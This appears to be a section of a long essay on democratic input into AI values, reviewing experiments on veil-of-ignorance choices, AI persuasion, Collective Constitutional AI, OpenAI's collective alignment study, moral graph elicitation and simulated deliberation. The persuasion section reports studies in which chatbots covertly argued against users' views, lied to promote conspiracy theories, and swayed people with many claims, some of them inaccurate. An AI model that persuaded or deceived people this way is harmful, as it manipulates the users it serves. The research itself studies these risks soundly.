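In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst off, with odds between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high. In the largest study of the basic game, with 890 people, the odds were 2.6 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 72%. The effect disappeared in the study that replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed people only charts of the results. Evidently, the wording of a rule can affect whether people think about it morally.

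The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again, with everyone knowing their own position. In the 890-person study, some people who had first chosen to help the worst off would now gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had made their first choice behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the others. This is a more demanding test than asking people whether they approve of a statement, because participants believed they would lose something by being generous, although the second choice was hypothetical.

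Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect to thinking about fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in what they chose behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitude to risk. However, people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been rationalising their choice. People behind the veil also favoured the worst off more often in the study that told them the other players were bots, which is hard to explain by fairness because there were no other people to be fair to.

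The results support Gabriel's expectation that people behind a veil would want AI to help the worst off, at least when they have only two principles to choose from. They are only indirectly relevant to Kitcher's ideal, in which people deliberate without a veil. The participants who knew their field do not represent Kitcher's deliberators, because they never heard from anyone with a poor field. The experiment could add a third group, who would know their fields and talk to the other players before choosing. If this group chose to help the worst off as often as people behind the veil did, that would be evidence that mutual engagement can have the same effect as the veil. If not, Kitcher's ideal would require more than a short conversation can provide.

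### How persuasive an AI tutor might be

Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that an AI system could brief people before they deliberate, using balanced material that organisers had vetted. It could also answer each person's questions and help less confident writers express themselves. They warn, however, that private coaching builds rapport, which creates a risk of manipulation.

Experiments on persuasion show how large that risk could be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average change in the direction the persuader wanted, compared with people who had chatted to an AI about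 something unrelated.

| Persuader | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

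The debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

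A persuasive tutor could still be a good one if people changed their minds because they had learned something. Hackenburg and colleagues found reasons to doubt that persuasion came from learning. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants' satisfaction with an AI tutor would therefore be poor evidence of its quality. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that in an earlier study, chatbots were most persuasive when their arguments were dense with facts and evidence, but that denser arguments tended to be less accurate.

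Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections held months after a conversation, but participants in a deliberation who vote the same afternoon would do so when the effect is strongest. An opinion that mostly fades within months may not count as a tutored preference. Organisers could hold a second vote some months later and give it more weight.

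Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much weaker persuasion in a more natural setting. They assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

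The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a long political argument. But organisers of a deliberation do ask people to spend an hour with a tutor on one subject. The open conversation, which had a large effect, is therefore better evidence of what an AI tutor could do.

### Whether safeguards would make the tutor trustworthy

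One possible safeguard is to tell the AI to inform people and not to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) comes close to testing this in conversations about conspiracy theories. The researchers told one version of the AI to persuade people. Another version could give relevant facts and counterarguments but was not told to persuade. Belief still fell by an average of 11.6 points among people who talked to the second version, with no detectable difference from the first. The effect was much weaker when the researchers told the AI to persuade without using evidence.

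This is good news for countering conspiracy theories, because the facts count against them. It also means that an AI tutor isn't neutral just because its instructions don't tell it to persuade. Somebody has to choose which facts it presents, and on a question about values, different selections of true facts could lead people to opposite conclusions.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the AI was free to lie, it could substantially raise or lower belief, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling it to provide only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections could undo the damage. But a rule against false claims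 would not catch misleading omissions, such as a tutor leaving out the suicide forums.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing an AI's intention to persuade weakened its influence on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment, by an estimated 2 points or more. A similar warning made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*, but that experiment was too imprecise to rule out a reduction of up to about 6 points, so the two results may be compatible. If nobody had told an AI tutor to persuade, it would have no such intention to disclose. Participants would instead need to know who built it, who chose its material and what those people wanted.

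Kitcher's version of the deliberative poll also depends on citizens who press the experts until their doubts are settled, and people may press an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI. Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more than those who thought it was a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The topics were trivial, and people may resist harder when they care about the answer. To encourage questioning, organisers could have people question an AI tutor in small groups, where one person's doubt might prompt another's.

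Slowing the tutor down would make it less persuasive, as it did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, but people who talked to the slower AI also felt that they had learned less. Since inaccurate claims can make people feel that they have learned something, organisers would need to test what people had learned before deciding whether the slower AI had taught them less.

Organisers could replace a deliberative poll's competing experts with rival AI tutors, each making the best case for a different policy. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides use the same technology, its suppliers can tilt the outcome by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A developer that supplied both tutors for a debate about its own chatbot could make one slightly more fluent than the other, and participants probably wouldn't notice. Different companies, or a public body,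 would have to build the tutors, and outsiders would need to check beforehand that the tutors could argue their cases equally well.

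## Developers' trials of public input into model behaviour

Most of the assemblies and experiments on AI values have ended with a report or survey results, which developers are free to ignore. A few projects have connected public input to a model more directly. Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had voted for, and OpenAI used people's rankings of chatbot answers to propose changes to its Model Spec. OpenAI also supported researchers who asked people which of two values was wiser. This comes closer than a vote to measuring a tutored preference.

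### How Collective Constitutional AI collected its principles

Anthropic's training method, constitutional AI, has a language model compare answers against a list of written principles. In 2023 the company and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried replacing Anthropic's list with one from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's short account of the project, says they did this because a small number of developers set the values of AI models and the public has little opportunity to weigh in. The non-profit's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* says it found constitutional AI promising because written principles steer a model directly.

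*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the full research paper, describes each step. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match them by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this screen had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the screen may have excluded many people who would still be affected by the technology.

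The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but did not discuss the statements with one another.

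The researchers then removed about three-quarters of the statements, leaving 275. They took out duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They had a sensible technical reason for removing that statement, since a chatbot in 2023 had no way to report anybody, but they also removed a question about values from the vote. An AI agent that can send emails is able to report people, and people disagree sharply about whether it should inform on its users.

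### How Polis finds agreement between groups

Polis looks for statements that people with different outlooks support. It first uses principal components analysis to turn each person's votes into a point on a flat map, with people who voted alike placed close together. It then uses k-means clustering to divide the points into groups, which produced two groups in this case.

Each statement then gets a score for group-aware consensus:

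score = (estimated chance that a member of group A agrees) × (estimated chance that a member of group B agrees).

Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200, and they vote on two statements:

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.48 |
| Second statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The two statements would tie in an ordinary vote, but Polis ranks the second far higher because the first divides the smaller group. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but only if the minority is large and distinctive enough for the software to identify it. Ten disabled participants with a shared objection would probably be placed in one of the two large groups, where their objection would barely affect the ranking.

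Participants in the real trial mostly agreed with each other. The median score was 0.70. On a separate measure of polarisation, which runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split, the median statement scored 0.25, the same as a statement with 80% in favour and 5% against would. But many statements were so general that agreeing with them committed participants to nothing. A later critique of the method lists examples from Polis, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing".

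The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. The lowest score kept was about 0.72. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no correct cut-off. They chose this one partly because a constitution of familiar length was more likely to work with their training software.

Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Three people did the merging independently and then settled their differences. They gave no extra weight to ideas that many participants had submitted, or to ideas that participants cared about most.

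### What the public's principles changed

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also more often described what the model should do, while Anthropic's concentrated on what the model should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random starting point. On general tests the two models were almost identical:

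| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, as raters judged it | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as raters judged it | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use chess-style Elo scores. Raters found Anthropic's version very slightly more harmless, giving it a 22-point lead, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant.

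The models differed most clearly on a test of social bias, which measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including race, age and religion. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. However, only one model was trained on each constitution, so some of the gap could be due to chance variation in training.

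The public model was also less representative of American political opinion than the standard one, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give an opinion. That may be what participants wanted, since they had asked for an unbiased assistant, and someone with strong political views can without contradiction want a chatbot that expresses none. A developer that tried to copy the public's opinions into a model would miss this preference.

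When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Such examples are suggestive, but the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences and had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

By Kitcher's standard, the trial's greatest weakness is that participants voted on principles without seeing how a model would behave under them. Someone might support "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic" but dislike the tidy list of arguments that a model following it would give a person in despair who asks about assisted dying. Participants also did not vote on which principle should take priority when two conflict, so the researchers left that to the model. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour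 and letting them deliberate, which would address the first problem and perhaps some of the second.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI began its work with the public by asking about the risks of AI. In a June 2023 pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project, described in OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, Americans ranked the risks that most concerned them. The organisers expected the ranking to inform OpenAI's tests and its criteria for releasing models. By early 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for much broader public input.

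OpenAI published a fuller study, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. It surveyed about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec. Each saw between five and twenty requests on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, gave their reasons, and wrote and scored criteria for a good reply.

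This task avoids the vagueness of the Polis statements. Most people would find it easier to choose among four answers to a question about abortion than to judge a principle about "objectivity". But OpenAI chose the requests and generated the answers, so participants could not raise a subject the company had overlooked.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Four answers make six pairs, so if OpenAI counted pairs, a typical participant and the model ordered about five of the six the same way, while two random rankings would agree on three on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity.

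The figure supports the Spec less strongly than it appears to. As OpenAI acknowledges, earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec. Where the Spec left a choice open, the ranker could have picked the answer people usually like, and OpenAI would have counted this as agreement with the Spec. A useful check would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Spec and see how far agreement fell.

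### Which changes OpenAI accepted and refused

Participants disagreed with the Spec mostly about the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against participants' stated reasons. The researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but it could handle far more people.

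All the proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, gives the results for three:

| Subject | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Made clear that the Spec allows it whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it manipulates people by exploiting their particular characteristics | The old wording was ambiguous |
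| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused to allow more of it, although many participants wanted this | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed it, although a large share of participants supported it | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports the same decisions and adds that participants may not fully weigh safety during a short ranking exercise.

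OpenAI defends its caution similarly. Participants judged each answer separately, without considering, for instance, what allowing erotica would mean for children's safety. The study also did not ask them to consider what happens when millions of people can order tailored political messages. In Kitcher's terms, the company was rejecting a raw preference because a tutored one might be different. The argument is respectable and may well be correct about political targeting, which mostly affects people who never see the request.

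But OpenAI could have tested it as a deliberative poll would, by explaining the risks to the same participants and asking them to rank the answers again. If most still wanted tailored content, OpenAI could have refused anyway, but it would have had to defend the decision as its own judgment. The company also did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant, and it lists this among the study's limitations.

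### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman argue that developers should stop looking for the most popular principle. They object that averaging people's values discards what some of them have learned from experience, and chooses "the fat middle of wisdom" over its forward edge. Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, records which values people see as improvements on others. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme supported the project, and Lowe did most of the work while employed at OpenAI.

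"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as something a person looks for when choosing because it matters in itself. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects what the person wants from the friendship.

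The procedure has four steps:

1. A participant chooses one of three difficult requests to a chatbot and says what the chatbot should consider in replying. One is from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion, one from a parent whose son will not do his homework, and one from someone asking about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant. If the answer is a slogan, it asks about a real choice the person has made and what they paid attention to. It then writes a "values card" listing those things, which the participant can edit.
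3. GPT-4 looks for pairs of cards in which one might improve on the other, and writes a story about a person who moves from the first value to the second. Other participants say whether the person became wiser.
4. When a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow between the cards. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

In the case of the boy and his homework, one arrow leads from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". A parent who makes this change might say they had wanted discipline to help their son achieve something, and then found that curiosity did this better. Participants saw no such improvement between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, which are different goods, so moving between them is only a change of focus.

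Klingefjord and colleagues find the wisest values for a given situation with PageRank, an algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links they receive. If some participants judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and others judge a third value wiser than curiosity, the third value receives part of the support for curiosity. The researchers compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, then following the chain of recommendations.

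### What 500 Americans produced

The researchers recruited 500 people to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The process typically took 15 minutes. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgments. Afterwards, 89% of participants said their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had judged a different one wiser. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

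Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises, with 300 people in each, and their own method scored better on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy. This may be because people feel better represented after a personal interview than after clicking "agree". A fairer test would compare the method with another interview that did not ask about wisdom.

The most interesting result comes from 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in them was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' judgments came in, this value rose to the top under PageRank, but it slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. Nobody had told participants whose experience was relevant. An ordinary poll cannot give weight to relevant experience in this way, and Kitcher's procedure can do so only if somebody first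 decides who the tutors should be. But the result concerns one value in one scenario, and that value came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations.

The method comes close to Kitcher's idea of a tutored preference because participants judged whether a change of mind was an improvement. But they mostly judged a fictional person's change of mind instead of revising their own values, and they learned no new facts, such as what happens to people after a chatbot refuses to help them.

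The stories are a more serious problem. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and AI systems are very good at persuasion. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could measure this by showing half the participants an equally convincing story about the opposite change, in which a parent outgrows a naive faith in curiosity and learns the worth of discipline. If most of those participants approved of that story too, the arrows would mainly reflect GPT-4's choice of which stories to tell.

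The interviews can also change what a person says. In one conversation included in the paper, a participant began by writing that abortion was murder. GPT-4 asked about her own life and produced a card on helping users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists in a false faith. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users, although the exercise was meant to guide a chatbot that everyone uses. She accepted the card with the condition "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked her and ended the interview.

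Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success because it revealed a personal value beneath an ideological slogan. It did, but it also removed the participant's central claim, that one religion is true and the others are not. Kitcher's ideal endorsement also excludes such claims, but it openly counts them as errors, so a critic can object. A participant who sees only a friendly summary of her views may not notice that her claim is missing.

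### Who decided what

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment study | Moral graph elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 US adults who had heard of generative AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | 500 US adults |
| What they were taught | Brief instructions and answers to common questions | No briefing on wider risks, but they saw sample answers | No new facts, but they read stories about changing values |
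| Whether they talked to one another | No, but they voted on one another's statements | No | No, but they judged one another's values |
| Who set the questions | Researchers wrote 21 statements and participants added the rest | OpenAI chose the requests and the answers | Researchers chose three requests |
| Who had the final say | Votes ranked the statements; researchers moderated them and set the cut-off | OpenAI's internal review | Participants' judgments ranked the values; GPT-4 wrote the cards and stories |
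| Whether a model changed | Yes, an experimental one | OpenAI announced changes to the Spec, which guides training | The 2024 study did not train one |

None of the three trials let participants talk to each other, so they provide less evidence about mutual engagement than Meta's forums, where people at least met. The strength of the three trials is that they dealt with the later steps of turning what people say into what a model does, which assemblies usually leave to others.

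### Whether the trials lend legitimacy without giving up power

A company that consults the public but keeps every decision for itself may get credit for being democratic without giving up any control. Philosophers have made a version of this charge. Steingrüber and Baum warn that some approaches may be "democratic in name only", and discuss an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that none of the current proposals, including constitutional AI, is truly democratic. Steingrüber and Baum reply that this argument confuses training a model with choosing its principles. Constitutional AI works equally well with principles from a panel of philosophers or from a national vote, so whether the result is democratic depends on how people chose the principles.

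On that test, Anthropic's participants had considerable influence, because their votes determined most of the public constitution, but it governed only an experimental model that mattered little. OpenAI's Spec matters a great deal, but participants had much less influence over it. Their preferences reached it only if the company's reviewers agreed, and OpenAI states that it is less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stands in its chain of command. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that users cannot override, although it arguably needs influence over those rules most.

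The developers do not claim to have given the public control. Huang and colleagues write that they do not take lightly the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy", and deny that their participants speak for the US public as a whole. They also worry that their method could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run. OpenAI lists legitimacy among its study's limitations, because people may find it hard to interpret a process with so many automated parts. It justifies the study on the grounds that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. This is a good reason to consult people, and it also counts against letting OpenAI make the final decision.

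Both companies published their participants' responses, which counts against the charge that they wanted only favourable publicity. An outsider can take the Polis votes, choose a different cut-off, and see which principles appear or disappear. OpenAI also published proposals it had turned down and its reasons. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to reveal that many participants wanted something it refused. Publishing the reasons also partly meets Longino's norm of uptake, which requires a community to answer criticism but not always to accept it.

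The companies' later actions give the charge more force. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, credits the public trial with one new principle, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). The document, *Claude's Constitution*, calls itself the final authority on Anthropic's vision for its model Claude, and says that many people "at Anthropic and beyond" contributed to it, as did several Claude models. Commenting on a draft can improve it greatly, but it doesn't give outside contributors a vote.

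Anthropic has also consulted far more people than any assembly could. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a March 2026 study in which nearly 81,000 users explained their hopes and fears about AI. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The team behind the study says it uses its research to change how Claude behaves. But all the participants were already Claude users who had chosen to answer, and their hopes, such as having more time for life outside work, do not settle what the model should do when people disagree. The study is very good market research that a developer should want, but the number of participants does not give them authority over how Claude behaves.

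OpenAI still presents public input as part of its plans. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in mechanisms like collective alignment to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, and the company invited comments on the October 2026 revision. Neither company would have to abandon its safety rules to give the public some real power. OpenAI could begin with questions where it could accept any likely answer, such as how an assistant should treat a user's old resolution about desserts, and promise to train the model on whatever a well-briefed, representative group decided.

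## Predicting what informed people would endorse

OpenAI could have briefed its participants and asked them again before rejecting some of their wishes, but no company can do that for every rule in a model specification. A good estimate of what informed people would say is useful even if nobody can know the exact outcome of Kitcher's ideal deliberation. Political scientists have made such estimates from ordinary surveys since the 1990s, and AI researchers are now trying to simulate the deliberation itself.

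### Estimating informed opinion from a survey

Some people in any survey already know a lot about its subject. The method of "enlightened preferences" uses their answers to estimate what everyone would think with the same knowledge. The economist Bryan Caplan explained the steps on Econlib (2008):

1. A survey gives people a short quiz about politics and asks for their opinions on policy, along with their income, gender, party and so on.
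2. A statistician fits an equation that predicts each opinion from the quiz score and the other characteristics. Knowledge may have a different effect in different groups.
3. The statistician gives everyone the top quiz score, leaves their other characteristics unchanged, and averages the opinions that the equation predicts.

Suppose a survey asks whether an AI assistant should decline to discuss assisted dying, and the fitted equation is

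P = 0.70 − 0.40K + 0.10S + 0.20KS,

where P is the chance that a person says yes, K is their quiz score from 0 to 1, and S is 1 for people aged 60 or over and 0 for everyone else.

| | Share of population | Average quiz score | Support now | Predicted support at full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 70% | 0.50 | 50% | 30% |
| 60 or over | 30% | 0.25 | 75% | 60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.43 | 57.5% | 39% |

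An ordinary poll would show a majority for declining, while the method predicts a clear majority against it. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus 1998) applied the method to American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 and found that the public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone had been equally well informed.

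The method assumes that uninformed people, once informed, would think what informed people with the same measured characteristics already think. This fails if the two groups also differ in some way that the survey didn't measure. In another population, for example, half the people have cared for a dying relative. Four in five carers do well on the quiz, but only one in five of the others do. Just 20% of carers want the assistant to decline, compared with 70% of the others, and knowing the quiz answers makes no difference within either group. Support for declining is therefore 30% among high scorers and 60% among low scorers. A statistician who hadn't asked about caring would predict that teaching everyone the facts would cut support from 45% to 30%, when in fact it would change nobody's mind.

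Adding a survey question about caring would fix this example, but no survey can cover every experience that might matter. Caplan, whose own results resemble Althaus's, reports in *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* that the political scientist Robert Erikson remained unconvinced even though Althaus had controlled for many characteristics.

In the most useful check, Sturgis (2003) applied the statistical method and Fishkin's deliberative polling to the same people and got broadly similar estimates. Knowledge strongly affected individuals' opinions, but many of the changes cancelled out, so collective opinion shifted modestly overall, with large shifts on a significant minority of issues. The agreement is encouraging, although two methods that both predict small changes will often agree.

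The method still leaves out much of what Kitcher means by a tutored preference. Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who says perfect information includes whatever people would learn by living through the consequences of each choice, which no quiz can test. The equation also has no term for mutual engagement, which changed the politics student's ranking in the invented case about assisted dying. For many questions about AI, the best-informed people in a survey would be those who build it, so their opinions might reflect their jobs as much as their knowledge.

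### Yudkowsky's ideal and Leike's plan

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a future superintelligent AI. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who wants a diamond asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helpful AI would give them box B. For humanity as a whole, the proposal adds the condition that people had grown up further together, and the AI would act where their extrapolated wishes agree.

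Like Kitcher, Yudkowsky starts from what people want, not from a moral theory, and corrects it for ignorance. But Kitcher's participants learn only what tutors and other participants can tell them, so real people could probably recognise their own wishes in the result. Yudkowsky's extrapolated people are cleverer as well as better informed, and he worried about the "distance" between a person and their extrapolated wish, meaning how hard it would be to explain that wish to the person. Kitcher also requires everyone to give weight to other people's wishes, whereas in Yudkowsky's version a selfish person becomes kinder only if they wish to be kinder or would have become so by growing up with others.

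The two ideals also treat disagreement differently. Kitcher's participants vote when they cannot agree, while Yudkowsky's AI would mostly refrain from acting. Restraint is sensible for a machine that could remake the world, but it is less useful for a chatbot asked about assisted dying, because declining to answer is one of the options people disagree about.

Yudkowsky left the calculation to the future AI. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, suggested starting with language models. *사회적가치도입을위한제안* (Leike, 2023), a Korean translation of an English post, presents this as a personal idea, not the company's plan. Groups of people would deliberate about questions of value, and developers would train a model on the records. The model would then simulate many more deliberations on other questions. Leike's examples include whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist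 joke and which scientific research to pursue, the question Kitcher originally asked.

A developer that could afford to hold ten assemblies might use a model to simulate ten thousand, one for every example in its specification. But a model trained on real deliberations would at best predict what an actual assembly would decide, and Kitcher's ideal assembly might decide differently.

### The best result so far

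Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried part of this plan in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025). Their data came from 2,290 people in Britain who had worked in small groups with the mediator from the Habermas Machine. They trained language models to write the criticism a particular person would have written, given that person's opinion and the mediator's draft statement. They then tested the models on 462 people and a set of questions left out of the training.

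By their definition, a representative is good if it leads the group to an outcome that the participants would value equally, even if its words differ from the person's. One participant had warned that an overly severe wealth tax would make rich people move their money elsewhere. The larger trained model made the same point in its own words, while the smaller one only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance.

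When trained models wrote all the participants' criticisms, the final statements scored about as well as those based on the real criticisms. Statements based on untrained models' criticisms scored significantly worse. This is good evidence that training on real deliberations helps, including with new people and new questions. However, the new questions came from the same collection of British political issues, and the scores were a program's estimates of how much the participants would have liked each statement.

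The test was also poor at detecting harm to a minority. When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism, the final statements differed little by a second program's measure, whichever model had written the replacement. They think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying criticisms. A representative could therefore misstate a lone dissenter's objection and still score almost as well. Jarrett and colleagues intend the models for testing ways of making decisions, and do not recommend them as substitutes for people.

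### Simulated publics compared with real ones

Jarrett's models started with each person's opinion on the question. Researchers who gave language models only a description of each person got much worse results.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce a deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They used six language models, each playing 498 citizens. Every simulated citizen had the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real survey respondent. The citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side:

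| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

With all six models, the simulation ended with a majority for halting construction, although the real panel had recommended resuming it. All six correctly stated the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly. The simulated debate was less extensive than the real event, which gave participants three days with experts and moderators. But five of the six models were already significantly wrong before anyone had received any information.

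The simulated citizens were also too alike. In a separate comparison with national surveys, Jang and colleagues looked at pairs of people of the same sex, age group, education and region. Two real people picked the same two policy options 4% to 8% of the time, while two simulated people did so 46% or 47% of the time. The model also reversed the differences between demographic groups about as often as it got them right. A simulation like this might include a woman of the campaigner's age and region, but she would probably hold much the same views as the other simulated women like her.

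Kitcher's participants are supposed to change their positions because of one another, but the agents in these debates mostly didn't. Although they answered one another, gave reasons for both sides and often changed position, the groups ended in nearly the same place in five of the six models when the researchers let each agent see only its own earlier remarks. Agents were also less likely to accept an argument when the researchers attributed it to another participant than when they gave no source. When the researchers labelled the argument as the agent's own earlier remark, between 81% and 93% switched sides.

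In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) found that different models made different errors when simulating voters. They compared the simulations with America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters deliberated about policy. The real voters' hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after the event. Among simulated voters who read the briefing, hostility rose by 0.50 points when they were simulated by GPT-5.1. It fell five to seven times as much as among the real voters with three other models, and hardly changed with the fifth.

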